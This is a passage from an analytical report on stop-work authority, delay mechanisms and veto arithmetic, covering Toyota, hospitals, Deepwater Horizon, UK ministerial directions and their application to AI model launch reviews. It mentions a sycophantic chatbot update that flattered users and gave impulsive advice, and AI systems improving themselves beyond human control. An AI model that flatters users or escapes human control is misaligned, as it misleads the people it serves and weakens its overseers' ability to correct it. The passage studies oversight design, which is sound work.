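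Few pulls of the cord stop the line. A Harvard Business School case study by Kazuhiro Mishina found that a worker at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Flinchbaugh's model, which uses data from the case study, assumes one line stop for every 550 completed jobs. The two figures are consistent, since a worker completes roughly 500 jobs in a shift at about a minute per job. Toyota can tolerate so many alarms because the great majority require only a short walk by a team leader.

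### Ford's unused cord

*The triumph of lean production*, the BBC article (Schifferes, 2007), compared Georgetown with Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Ford had also installed cords, but its workers pulled them only twice a week. Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The plants differed in other ways, and he did not explain how the pulls were counted, but a difference in the number of problems workers met can hardly explain a thousandfold gap in pulls.

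Liker later gave a fuller explanation to the consultant Mark Graban, whose Lean Blog post *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) now includes it. Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had created team leaders who did not work on the line and so were free to answer a pull. Then Ford's finance department announced that it would compare the plant with another that built the same trucks without team leaders, and might abolish the role if it did not prove its worth. Liker believes the system would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it.

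Workers who stop the line need a quick answer, and employing enough team leaders to give one is a large permanent expense. Flinchbaugh gives a ratio of one team leader for every six to ten workers, which can look wasteful if they are judged only by the cars they build. Liker and Meier advise companies not to install cords until they have people who can respond. Graban has seen a hospital set up a "stop the line" system for patient safety that sent calls to an e-mail inbox, or to a telephone that sometimes went to voicemail.

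Even with enough team leaders, a worker has a reason not to pull the cord. Pulling it immediately lights a lamp with the worker's station number and brings a supervisor over, whereas a missed defect will trouble somebody else later. Lean Blog argues that whether workers pull the cord depends on how the supervisor reacts in the first ten seconds, especially when the worker turns out to be wrong, or wrong twice in a row. This is a consultant's judgement rather than an experimental finding, but it is consistent with the figures. If eleven pulls in twelve never stop the line, a worker who expected a scolding for each of those eleven would soon stop pulling the cord.

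### Stopping in hospitals

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted Toyota's methods in 2002. Its staff must use a 24-hour hotline to report anything likely to harm a patient, and must stop whatever they are doing that could make it worse. In serious cases the hospital can take a staff member off duty until it resolves the problem. Furman and Caplan, in *Applying the Toyota Production System* (2007), counted more than 6,000 patient safety alerts by the end of 2006. The count shows that the hospital's staff, unlike Ford's, use the system, but it can't show how many alerts halted treatment or whether patients were safer for it.

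The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has scheduled pauses, so a nurse with a doubt does not have to interrupt the surgeon to raise it. The team goes through the checklist's 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, just before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. In the pause before the incision, everyone gives their name and role and confirms the patient, the operation and the site on the body. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses then each mention anything that worries them.

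Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist because of these results.

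From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate fell only slightly, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

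The two results differ less than they seem to. In the four hospitals in rich countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could also have been chance. Most of the improvement came from hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. Ontario's hospitals started from a lower rate than either group, partly no doubt because many of their operations were minor and a fifth were on the eye. But the Ontario figures do rule out an effect as large as the original one. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths nearly halved, while the Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise.

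Urbach and colleagues suspected that many Ontario teams were merely ticking boxes. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations, but nobody required them to train their teams. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on medical error who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, doubted those figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations, and deaths fell only among the patients in those operations. That comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams probably skip items when a patient is in a desperate state.

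The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. Its hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local project leader and a full-time data collector. People tend to work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Neither study had a control group. Later analyses have not settled the matter. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses that linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, and rated confidence in their results as critically low.

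Neither study reports how often somebody spoke during the pause and the surgeon changed course, which would be the most useful number for assessing stop-the-line authority. Haynes and colleagues required team briefings but could not measure whether they took place. They found that teams carried out all six of the basic precautions they tracked, such as giving antibiotics on time, for 57 per cent of patients, up from 34 per cent. The checklist may have saved lives mainly by reminding people of things they already agreed on. If so, the results would be little evidence of whether a nurse can stop a surgeon.

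### Can training make people challenge a superior?

Researchers have tested that more directly by staging mistakes. In a typical experiment, a clinician treats a mannequin while an actor or a briefed colleague does something wrong, and the researchers record whether the clinician objects. Much of the training teaches set phrases for objecting. Under one common method, the two-challenge rule, people question a decision twice and then take the matter to someone else if they get no good answer.

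*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two similar studies with conflicting results. In both, anaesthetists attended a workshop on speaking up and faced staged errors by surgeons, nurses and other anaesthetists. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that participants challenged others more after the workshop. Raemer and colleagues, who randomly assigned anaesthetists to attend the workshop before or after the test, found no significant difference. Pian-Smith and colleagues had told participants in advance that they would get chances to speak up, but the scores were still lower than the researchers had expected.

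A Swiss trial by Stutz and colleagues, summarised in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, randomly assigned operating-room staff to a simulation or a video about hygiene. Neither made the 85 participants feel significantly safer about taking risks in front of colleagues. The simulation group said they were more willing to speak up, but saying so on a questionnaire doesn't show that they would. An older review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which junior doctors actually spoke up more after training, and three in which more people felt able to.

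It may be more useful to train leaders than subordinates. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises this research for trying to make junior staff braver while ignoring how their leaders keep them quiet. In its 13 simulations, obstetricians deliberately made errors of judgement or behaved unprofessionally in front of unsuspecting colleagues. Twelve senior doctors later reflected on how leaders encourage or discourage a challenge. The study was too small, and of the wrong design, to show that training leaders works better. But Toyota's approach is consistent with the criticism, since it puts most of the effort into the person who responds when a worker pulls the cord.

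### Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon

Oil companies give their workers a similar right, called stop-work authority. BP and Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, both had such a policy on 20 April 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people.

That afternoon the crew lowered the pressure in the well to check that its cement seal would hold. With a good seal, the pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero once the crew released it. Instead it kept climbing back, and reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. *Deep Water* (2011), the final report of the presidential commission on the spill, recounts that Wyman Wheeler, a Transocean drilling supervisor, was convinced something was wrong and did not believe the explanations he heard. After his shift ended, his replacement attributed the reading to a "bladder effect",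 in which heavy drilling fluid supposedly pressed on a rubber seal. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow there, and accepted the result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400.

The federal offshore regulator concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the blowout. Fear may have been one reason. In a survey on the rig a month before the blowout, 46 per cent of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, although the surveyors rated the rig fairly strong on safety overall. The well was also weeks behind schedule, so stopping would have been expensive.

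Permission to stop was of little use to the Macondo crew once they had convinced themselves of an explanation. A team leader at Toyota can see that a seatbelt bolt is crooked, but the crew had to infer the state of a well more than three miles deep from two gauges that contradicted each other. The senior people who might have helped were the ones offering the bladder theory. Since 2013, US rules have required offshore operators to let anyone stop work without fear of reprisal when there is an imminent danger, but workers still have to recognise the danger.

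### Pausing a rollout and blocking a launch

Toyota's cord works under favourable conditions. A stop is short and cheap, and help comes at once. The fault is usually at the worker's own station, where two people can look at it together, and nobody blames a worker for a false alarm. An AI company can reproduce most of these conditions once a release has begun, but far fewer beforehand.

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and increases that share in stages. If a tester pauses the rollout at 1 per cent, the other 99 per cent keep the previous version, and a false alarm delays the rollout by a few hours. The boundary between two stages could serve as the fixed position. The rollout would continue to the end of its current stage while someone looked at the problem, and would go no further until they had dealt with it. A few days with a small share of users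 might have revealed the sycophancy in OpenAI's update, which reached everyone within about a day.

Someone would still have to respond when a tester called. Software companies usually keep an engineer on call for outages, but that engineer may not be good at judging a chatbot's manner, so the company would also need someone who is, with the power to keep the rollout paused. There is little experience with andon cords in software. *Andon Cords in Development Teams* (Ayers and Cohen, 2019) describes one team that tried a cord and reports a correlation between pulls and how quickly the team finished its work. The aim was to improve collaboration, so the result has little bearing on whether a cord would catch a harmful release.

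A small share of users can also be many people. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, a rollout stage covering 1 per cent of users would have exposed 5 million people. Some harms also develop too slowly to appear in a stage that lasts a few days. If a user came to depend on a flattering chatbot over several weeks, the harm would not show up in time for anyone to stop the rollout.

Before launch, a tester who finds that a model feels too eager to please is in a position more like Wheeler's. Blocking the release would also hold back improvements that nobody disputes. Nobody can correct a model's personality in 30 seconds, and retraining it has no obvious end date. Each compliment may be harmless by itself and only the accumulation worrying, so the tester can't point to a single faulty response. Two experienced reviewers could read the same conversations and disagree.

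False alarms are also harder to forgive before a launch than on an assembly line. A team leader who finds nothing wrong with a seatbelt knows within seconds that the alarm was false, and work resumes. If a tester blocks a launch, users never try the model, so nobody finds out whether the tester was right, and colleagues who lost weeks of work may keep believing the objection was groundless. A hold with a deadline would suit such a concern better than a cord. The tester could also ask for something smaller, such as a longer first stage of the release in which someone reads conversations to look for the behaviour. Managers could agree to that without accepting that the tester was right.

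A company that lets its testers pause a rollout should count how often they do it. If nobody has paused one in a year of frequent updates, the updates may all have been sound, but Dearborn's two cord pulls a week are a reason to ask the testers before assuming so.

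## How can an objection force a delay or an answer without being a veto?

A tester who can't point to a single faulty response is unlikely to be given the power to block a launch. The objection can still matter if it triggers a delay, if the decision-maker has to overrule it in writing, or if someone must reply by a fixed date. Parliaments, regulators and finance ministries have long relied on such arrangements. Much depends on what happens under the rules if nobody acts, a detail that is easy to overlook when drafting them.

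### The House of Lords

Until 1911 the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the British Parliament, could in effect veto legislation. It lost that power after blocking the government's "People's Budget" of 1909. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the Parliament Act 1911 barred the Lords from interfering in tax and spending and left them able only to delay other bills. The limit was two years, and a further Act cut it to one in 1949. Lawyers call this power a suspensive veto, but it is a hold because it expires.

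UK Parliament's *Legislation affecting the House of Lords* explains that a bill the Lords have delayed can become law without their consent only if the elected House of Commons reintroduces it in the following session and passes it again. If the government has lost interest or lost its majority by then, the bill dies. The Lords cannot block the bill permanently, but they can make the Commons decide twice, with a year of public debate in between.

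How long the Lords can delay a bill depends on its kind. They can hold up a bill on taxes or spending for at most a month, since a government cannot function without money. But they can veto any bill to prolong a parliament beyond five years, because a majority could use such a bill to stay in power.

Since 1949 the Commons has used this procedure to pass only four Acts, on war crimes, European elections, sexual offences and hunting with dogs. That count understates the Lords' influence because it leaves out every government that accepted a change to its bill to avoid a year's delay.

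The Commons also used the 1911 Act's procedure to weaken the Lords' power of delay. According to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, the post-war Labour government feared for its plans to nationalise industry, so in 1947 it put a bill to shorten the delay through the Commons. The bill became law in December 1949 without the Lords' agreement. A company whose product managers can rewrite the rules of the launch review should expect them to weaken it the first time a hold makes them miss an important date.

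### Thirty days at the FDA

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a clinical hold or lets the trial start sooner. The FDA does not usually send a letter of approval, according to UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application*, so a company that hears nothing for 30 days may begin.

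A worried reviewer therefore has to act within the month, and cannot impose a hold alone. The director of the division reviewing the application, or someone acting for the director, typically orders the hold. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company. It can impose the hold by telephone, but must explain it in writing within 30 days.

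Once a clinical hold is in place, the FDA's silence blocks the trial, which may not start until the agency says so. When the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why not. It may continue the hold because the company's answer has revealed new deficiencies, according to FDA's *SOPP 8201*, the procedure for vaccines and other biological products. A clinical hold can thus last indefinitely, which makes it closer to a veto that the company can get lifted by resolving the FDA's objections than to a hold in the sense used here. The automatic 30-day wait before a trial can start fits that sense better because it is time-limited.

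Reviewers can place a clinical hold on a drug trial if the application lacks enough information to assess the risk to patients. They do not have to show that the drug is dangerous. Under a similar rule, Roger Boisjoly, who could not quantify his concern about Challenger's cold seals, could have argued that the missing number was itself a reason to delay the launch.

If a company amends its application during the 30 days, FDA reviewers can either deal with the amendment in the time left or restart the 30 days from the day it arrived. AI companies often retrain a model shortly before launch, and without a similar rule, reviewers' objections may apply to a version that no longer exists.

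### What should happen when the clock runs out?

Suppose a tester had placed a three-day hold on HH, OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. If the update could go out automatically on the fourth day, a busy executive might wait and let the objection expire unread. If it could not go out until someone ruled on the objection, the tester would have something close to a veto until managers replied. The Parliament Acts avoid both problems by limiting how long a bill can be delayed but requiring its supporters to take a deliberate step to revive it afterwards. A similar rule for HH would have let a named executive release the update from the fourth day by signing for it, even if the tester still objected.

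In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One was a "speed limit" to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human control. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The proposal concerns development inside a company, not product launches, and it would not have delayed an update like HH.

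Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei said the wait might grow longer, and that even a limited delay would keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

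This wait begins without anyone having to object, so nobody has to risk a career to get it. But neither report mentions anything that must happen during the 14 days, or anyone who must approve what follows. Waiting alone doesn't show whether a worry is justified, but staff could use the two weeks to examine the model and try to find out.

Anthropic has also imposed delays that end when it meets a condition. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, improve. It also postponed the first stage of training its next models from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. A condition ties the delay to the problem, but someone has to judge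 when the company has met it, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. A fixed period is less closely tied to the problem, but leaves less room for dispute about when the delay should end.

### Ministerial directions

The British government has a well-developed form of reasoned override for public spending. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how it uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards for this official to apply. Regularity means that spending has legal authority and follows the rules. Propriety means that it meets high standards of public conduct. Value for money is judged against the alternatives, including doing nothing. Feasibility means that the department can carry out the plan properly and on time.

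If a minister's proposal fails any of these standards, the official first looks for a way to change it. If there is none and the minister still wants to proceed, the official must ask for a written direction and specify which standard the proposal fails. Once the minister gives one, the official carries it out "without further ado". The official also sends the papers to the government's chief auditor and to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine spending, and publishes the request and the direction unless the public interest requires secrecy. From then on the minister is accountable for the decision. However, a direction cannot make improper spending proper or authorise anything unlawful.

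The accounting officer can object without a measurement. The Treasury's "acid test" is whether the officer could justify the proposal if asked to defend it, so the burden of proof stays on the proposal. The minister's reply has no deadline and needs none, because the money stays unspent until the minister signs. But junior staff cannot use the procedure themselves and have to convince the accounting officer.

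Directions are rare. The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, contains none from 2011 to 2014. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reports seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Most of those 19 concerned pandemic support for businesses, which ministers knowingly funded although officials could not show it was good value. These figures are minimums, because some directions are confidential. When an MP asked in 2026 whether there had been any since July 2024, a Treasury minister replied that such information is not published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

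The low numbers have two plausible explanations. The Institute for Government says ministers normally choose another option once officials warn them that a policy may be poor value or impractical. On that view, the prospect of a published direction has most of its effect before anyone requests one. But officials may also be reluctant to ask. Civil Service World quotes Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, calling a direction the "nuclear option", much as executives at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared their own staff's filings to bombs. During the years after 2010 when directions were rare, the Institute for Government pointed out that 31 of 191 major government projects had one of the two worst ratings for delivery, although the official responsible for each had implicitly endorsed it as feasible and good value. Some of those projects may have been sound when they began,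 so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that officials were reluctant.

An exchange in February 2026 shows how little reasoning an override can contain. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary* correspondence concerns a proposed settlement relating to the outgoing Cabinet Secretary, the UK's top civil servant. Cat Little, the department's accounting officer, asked the Prime Minister for a direction on grounds of propriety and value for money. She added that he could take wider considerations into account, in particular the public interest in concluding the matter and avoiding distraction from the work of government. Starmer (2026) replied the same day in *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*. He repeated those two considerations, said he was satisfied that the public interest was met, and directed her to proceed.

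The Prime Minister had taken his reasons from the objector's own letter. They may have been good reasons, but having to supply them can hardly have made him reconsider. The exchange did establish who had made the decision, and Little sent copies of her request to the auditor and the chairs of two parliamentary committees. The exchange took less than a day, so a written override need not delay an urgent decision for long.

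On 26 June 2015 Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer, requested a direction before the government gave more money to Kids Company, a children's charity. The direction did not stop the grant, but it showed Parliament that ministers had gone ahead against advice. News that the charity might close came within weeks, and a colleague of Freeguard, in *Firm direction*, called this "rapid vindication". The charity closed that August. But a High Court judge found in 2021 that it would probably have survived if not for unfounded allegations of abuse, so its collapse is weak evidence that Heaton had judged its finances correctly.

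### Duties to answer

The law guarantees some US safety bodies a reply, even though they cannot delay a decision or require anyone to sign an override. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must also give a timetable for anything the department adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses.

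The NTSB has long reported that recipients act acceptably on about four in five of its recommendations. The 90-day deadline cannot explain all of that, because the figure also covers companies, states and other recipients that the deadline does not bind. The board's reputation and the publicity after a crash must explain part of it.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Department of Energy on safety at nuclear weapons sites. The Energy Secretary must accept or reject each of its recommendations within 45 days of publication, though the board can grant up to 45 more. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board can reaffirm or revise its view, and the Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. The Secretary publishes the decision and the reasons in the government's official journal and sends them to committees of Congress. Energy secretaries have accepted most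 of the board's recommendations, at least in part, but carrying them out has sometimes taken many years. The acceptance rate may be high partly because agreeing to a recommendation is easier than refusing it publicly.

A first answer often misses the point of an objection, and the second round lets the objectors say so before the decision becomes final.

Under *comply or explain*, a looser arrangement, the recipient of a recommendation must either follow it or state why not, publicly or on record. Large companies listed in London have had to do this with the UK's corporate governance code and its predecessors since the 1990s. Under the code, for example, the same person should not be both chair and chief executive, but a company may combine the roles if it tells its shareholders why.

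Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004 to find out whether this worked. Compliance rose over the period, which suggests that having to explain deterred some companies from departing from the code. But those that did depart often gave standard, uninformative explanations, and tended to continue departing from it for years. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, was still trying to improve the explanations in 2021. It asked companies to describe the background, give a convincing rationale, consider the risks and what they were doing about them, and say when they expected to comply. A company that overrides a tester's objection could be asked for nearly the same information.

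### When giving reasons changes the decision

These arrangements differ in who can set them off and in what happens if nobody responds:

| Device | Who triggers it | What they must show | Clock | If nobody acts | Who answers | Who reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords delay | A majority of the Lords | Nothing | About a year | The bill dies | The Commons, by passing the bill again | The public |
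| FDA's initial review | Every application | Nothing | 30 days | The trial may begin | The FDA, if it objects | The company |
| FDA clinical hold | Usually a division director | A deficiency, such as missing information | 30 days for the FDA to review a full response | The trial stays on hold | The company | FDA reviewers |
| Anthropic's wait | Automatic for each frontier model | Nothing | 14 days | The model may help build others | Nobody | Nobody |
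| Ministerial direction | The accounting officer | Failure to meet one of four standards | None | The money stays unspent | The minister | Auditors, MPs and usually the public |
| NTSB recommendation | The board | A safety reason | 90 days | The advice stays unanswered | The Transportation Secretary | The board and the public |
| Nuclear facilities recommendation | The board | A safety reason | 45 days, with a possible extension | The advice stays unanswered | The Energy Secretary | The board, Congress and the public |
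| Comply or explain | A company that departs from the code | Nothing | The annual report | The departure continues | The company's directors | Shareholders |

A duty to give reasons is most likely to change a decision when the reasons must be given before the decision takes effect. A minister has to sign before the department spends the money, and can still drop the plan. A company usually explains its governance in an annual report, when the directors are defending an arrangement already in place. OpenAI's account of why it had overruled its testers was much more candid than most such explanations, but it came out a week after the launch.

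The effect of an answer also depends on whether its reader can act on it. Ministers know that the Public Accounts Committee can publicly question officials about a direction. A shareholder who finds a company's explanation inadequate can vote against the directors or sell the shares, but has little reason to do either while profits are good. Companies tend to repeat an unchallenged explanation almost word for word the next year.

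Written reasons also become less useful when there are too many of them. A single direction can attract attention because there are usually so few, but MPs may well have examined each one less closely in 2020, when ministers issued 19. An executive who had to answer every tester's doubt in writing would soon have a standard paragraph ready. This is a reason to require a full written answer only to formal dissents and let staff settle ordinary flags in conversation.

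The reply to Little met most of these conditions but contained almost no reasoning, because the procedure didn't allow anyone to send it back. An AI company could let the objector reply once, within a day or so, if the answer ignores the objection. For HH, the objection was that the A/B test could not distinguish flattery from usefulness. Under this rule, an executive who answered only that users liked the update would have had to answer again.

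## What do vetoes and holds cost?

Stopping or delaying a launch does some good if the product is faulty and some harm if it is sound. Nobody knows which it is during the launch review, so a rule about objections can only be judged by its results over many launches.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of choosing projects when reviewers make mistakes. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an inventor needs only one of many investors to say yes. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. A launch review in which every reviewer has a veto is a hierarchy in this sense.

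### Ten vetoes

Suppose *n* reviewers each hold a veto, and each independently objects to a sound update with probability *f* and to a bad one with probability *d*. An update launches only if no reviewer objects, so the reviewers block a share 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of sound updates and let through a share (1 − *d*)ⁿ of bad ones.

The rates in the examples are invented unless a source is named. If any of ten reviewers can block an update, and each wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound updates, the review blocks 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, of sound updates. If each reviewer catches only 30 per cent of bad updates, 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 per cent, of bad updates get through. If 50 updates in 1,000 are bad, the review will block about 49 bad updates and 381 sound ones. Nearly nine in ten blocked updates will therefore be sound, even though each reviewer wrongly objects to only one sound update in 20.

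Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to the opposite danger, that one over-optimistic person out of many will do something the rest think unwise. They point out that a lone veto creates the same problem in reverse, because one over-pessimistic person can block something the rest think wise. The problem can arise even if nobody is selfish or biased.

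A company can also choose a rule between the two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the general case, in which a project needs a set number of approvals. For the same ten reviewers, the results depend heavily on how many objections it takes to block an update:

| Objections needed to block | Sound updates blocked | Bad updates launched |
|---|---|---|
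| 1 (everyone has a veto) | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% |
| 3 | 1% | 38% |
| 10 (one approval is enough) | Almost none | Almost all |

Requiring two objections instead of one saves about 299 sound updates in every 1,000 and lets through six more bad ones. The single veto is therefore better only if a bad launch does at least 50 times as much damage as losing a sound update. That is plausible for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but less so for most changes of tone. Requiring three objections instead of two saves another 71 sound updates and lets through 12 more bad ones, so the third objection is worth requiring if a bad launch does less than about six times as much damage as losing a sound update.

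Automated checks have the same problem. Spotify tests product changes against guardrail metrics, measures that must not get noticeably worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) shows that when a change has to pass every guardrail, adding more of them makes a harmless change more likely to fail but does not raise the risk of shipping a harmful one. The paper recommends designing each test so that it seldom fails a harmless change, which usually means running it on more users. Ten human reviewers would each have to cut their false objections to 0.5 per cent to keep the total near 5 per cent. They cannot enlarge their sample, so they could only become more reluctant to object, and would then miss more of the bad updates.

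### The break-even price of a hold

A hold does less harm than a veto when the objector is wrong, because the sound update still launches. But it is also less likely to stop a faulty update, because the people investigating may not find the fault in time.

Suppose that 5 per cent of updates are bad, and that somebody flags 40 per cent of the bad updates and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are bad and 20 of those are flagged, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. About 17 per cent of the 115 flagged updates are therefore bad. If every flag triggers a hold, and a hold on a bad update finds the fault half the time, the company makes 115 holds and finds 10 faults. If each bad launch does 100 units of damage, the holds prevent 1,000 units, or about 8.7 per hold. A hold is worthwhile if the delay does less damage than that.

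In general, a hold pays for itself if

*D* < *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

*D* is the cost of the delay, including the investigators' time and whatever users lose by waiting for the improvement. *L* is the loss from launching a bad update, and *q* is the chance that the hold finds the fault if there is one. *p* is the chance that a flagged update is bad. It depends on *b* (the share of all updates that are bad), *s* (the share of bad updates that are flagged), and *f* (here, the share of sound updates that anyone flags). The formula leaves out the cost of repairing a fault, which the company would probably have to pay sooner or later.

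With these figures, permanently blocking every flagged update would prevent all 20 bad launches but also stop 95 sound updates. If a sound update is worth more than about 21 units, blocking them all would do more harm than launching everything.

The formula also supports time limits. If each day of delay loses 2 units and three days are enough to find half the faults, the hold loses 6 units and gains 8.7. If four more days would raise the share of faults found from 50 to 60 per cent, they would gain less than 2 units and lose 8. An extension makes sense only if the first three days turn up evidence that the fault is more likely, or easier to find, than it first seemed.

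*D* may be larger than the lost days suggest. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery, with no evidence that fewer changes failed. Slow approval also led companies to release bigger batches less often, which was riskier. Frequent holds could have the same effect and raise *b*. But these findings are correlations, and they concern approvals that every change needs, whereas the hold in the example affects fewer than one update in eight. Such boards may also add little because they rarely object. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked at major technology changes in 2019, boards had approved over 90 per cent of them, and at some firms the board had never rejected one.

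### When rollback is quick, and when it is too late

If the company can undo a bad launch, *L* shrinks. For example, if rollback prevents 90 per cent of the damage, the loss falls from 100 units to 10, and the hold is worth less than 1 unit. If the concern is a misplaced button, a company should normally launch and monitor the results. Airbnb built a system that monitors experiments in near real time and can shut down a bad one automatically, though a false alarm may force a team to restart its experiment.

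An automatic shutdown depends on a change in a metric, and an unquantified concern by definition doesn't have a metric yet. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had to rely largely on users' complaints, and it began the full rollback three days after everyone had the new version. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the chatbot's impulsive advice. If rollback prevents only 20 per cent of the damage, the hold is worth about 7 units, not much less than it would be with no rollback. Bostrom and colleagues similarly point out that reversible actions in general can do harm before anyone notices the problem.

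A fast rollback can be almost irrelevant when nobody is measuring a slow harm, because the harm can take much longer to notice than to reverse. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version, but that version had been out for a month and was reportedly sycophantic too.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The ten vetoes stopped so many bad updates because each reviewer's mistakes were independent. People who share an office, training and test results will tend to miss the same things, so together they block fewer sound updates but let through many more bad ones. Ten reviewers who always agree are equivalent to one reviewer, who blocks 5 per cent of sound updates and lets through 70 per cent of bad ones. If they share one impression of half the updates and judge the other half independently, they block 23 per cent of sound updates and let through 36 per cent of bad ones.

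Companies increasingly use AI models as reviewers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how strongly such models' errors are correlated, using 28 language models that accepted or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs and answers to tricky questions. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between models from different families, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. It was typically close to 1 between repeated runs of one model, so taking a majority of three runs hardly helped. Setting the number of approvals required according to how serious each kind of error was, instead of using a simple majority, cut losses by about 13 per cent, and also allowing for correlation cut them by roughly another 3 points. Judging a chatbot's manner is a different task, and human testers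 may agree more or less than these models did, but a company that wants a better rule should probably start with how serious each kind of error would be.

A second flag is also worth less when it is correlated with the first. If two testers independently flag an update, each with the 40 and 10 per cent rates of the earlier example, the chance that it is bad rises from 17 to 46 per cent, and a hold is worth about 23 units. If the second tester only read the first one's message and agreed, the chance stays at 17 per cent. It therefore helps to collect testers' impressions before they talk to one another.

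### When objecting is free

Someone who faces no consequences for being wrong may flag an update to slow down a rival team, or flag everything to avoid blame later. If the share of sound updates that are flagged triples to 30 per cent, only 7 per cent of flagged updates are bad and a hold is worth 3.3 units. If people flag every update, a flag carries no information, and the hold becomes a standard waiting period worth 2.5 units.

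Making it harder to object is the obvious remedy, but the wrong deterrent does damage that is hard to see. Suppose fear of reprisal halves the number of flags on bad and sound updates alike. A flagged update is still bad 17 per cent of the time, so each hold is as worthwhile as before, but the holds now catch five faults in 1,000 updates instead of ten. A manager who checked only how often flags were right would notice no change. Asking objectors to name a behaviour and give a reason is a better deterrent, because this should be easier for someone who has seen something than for someone who has not.

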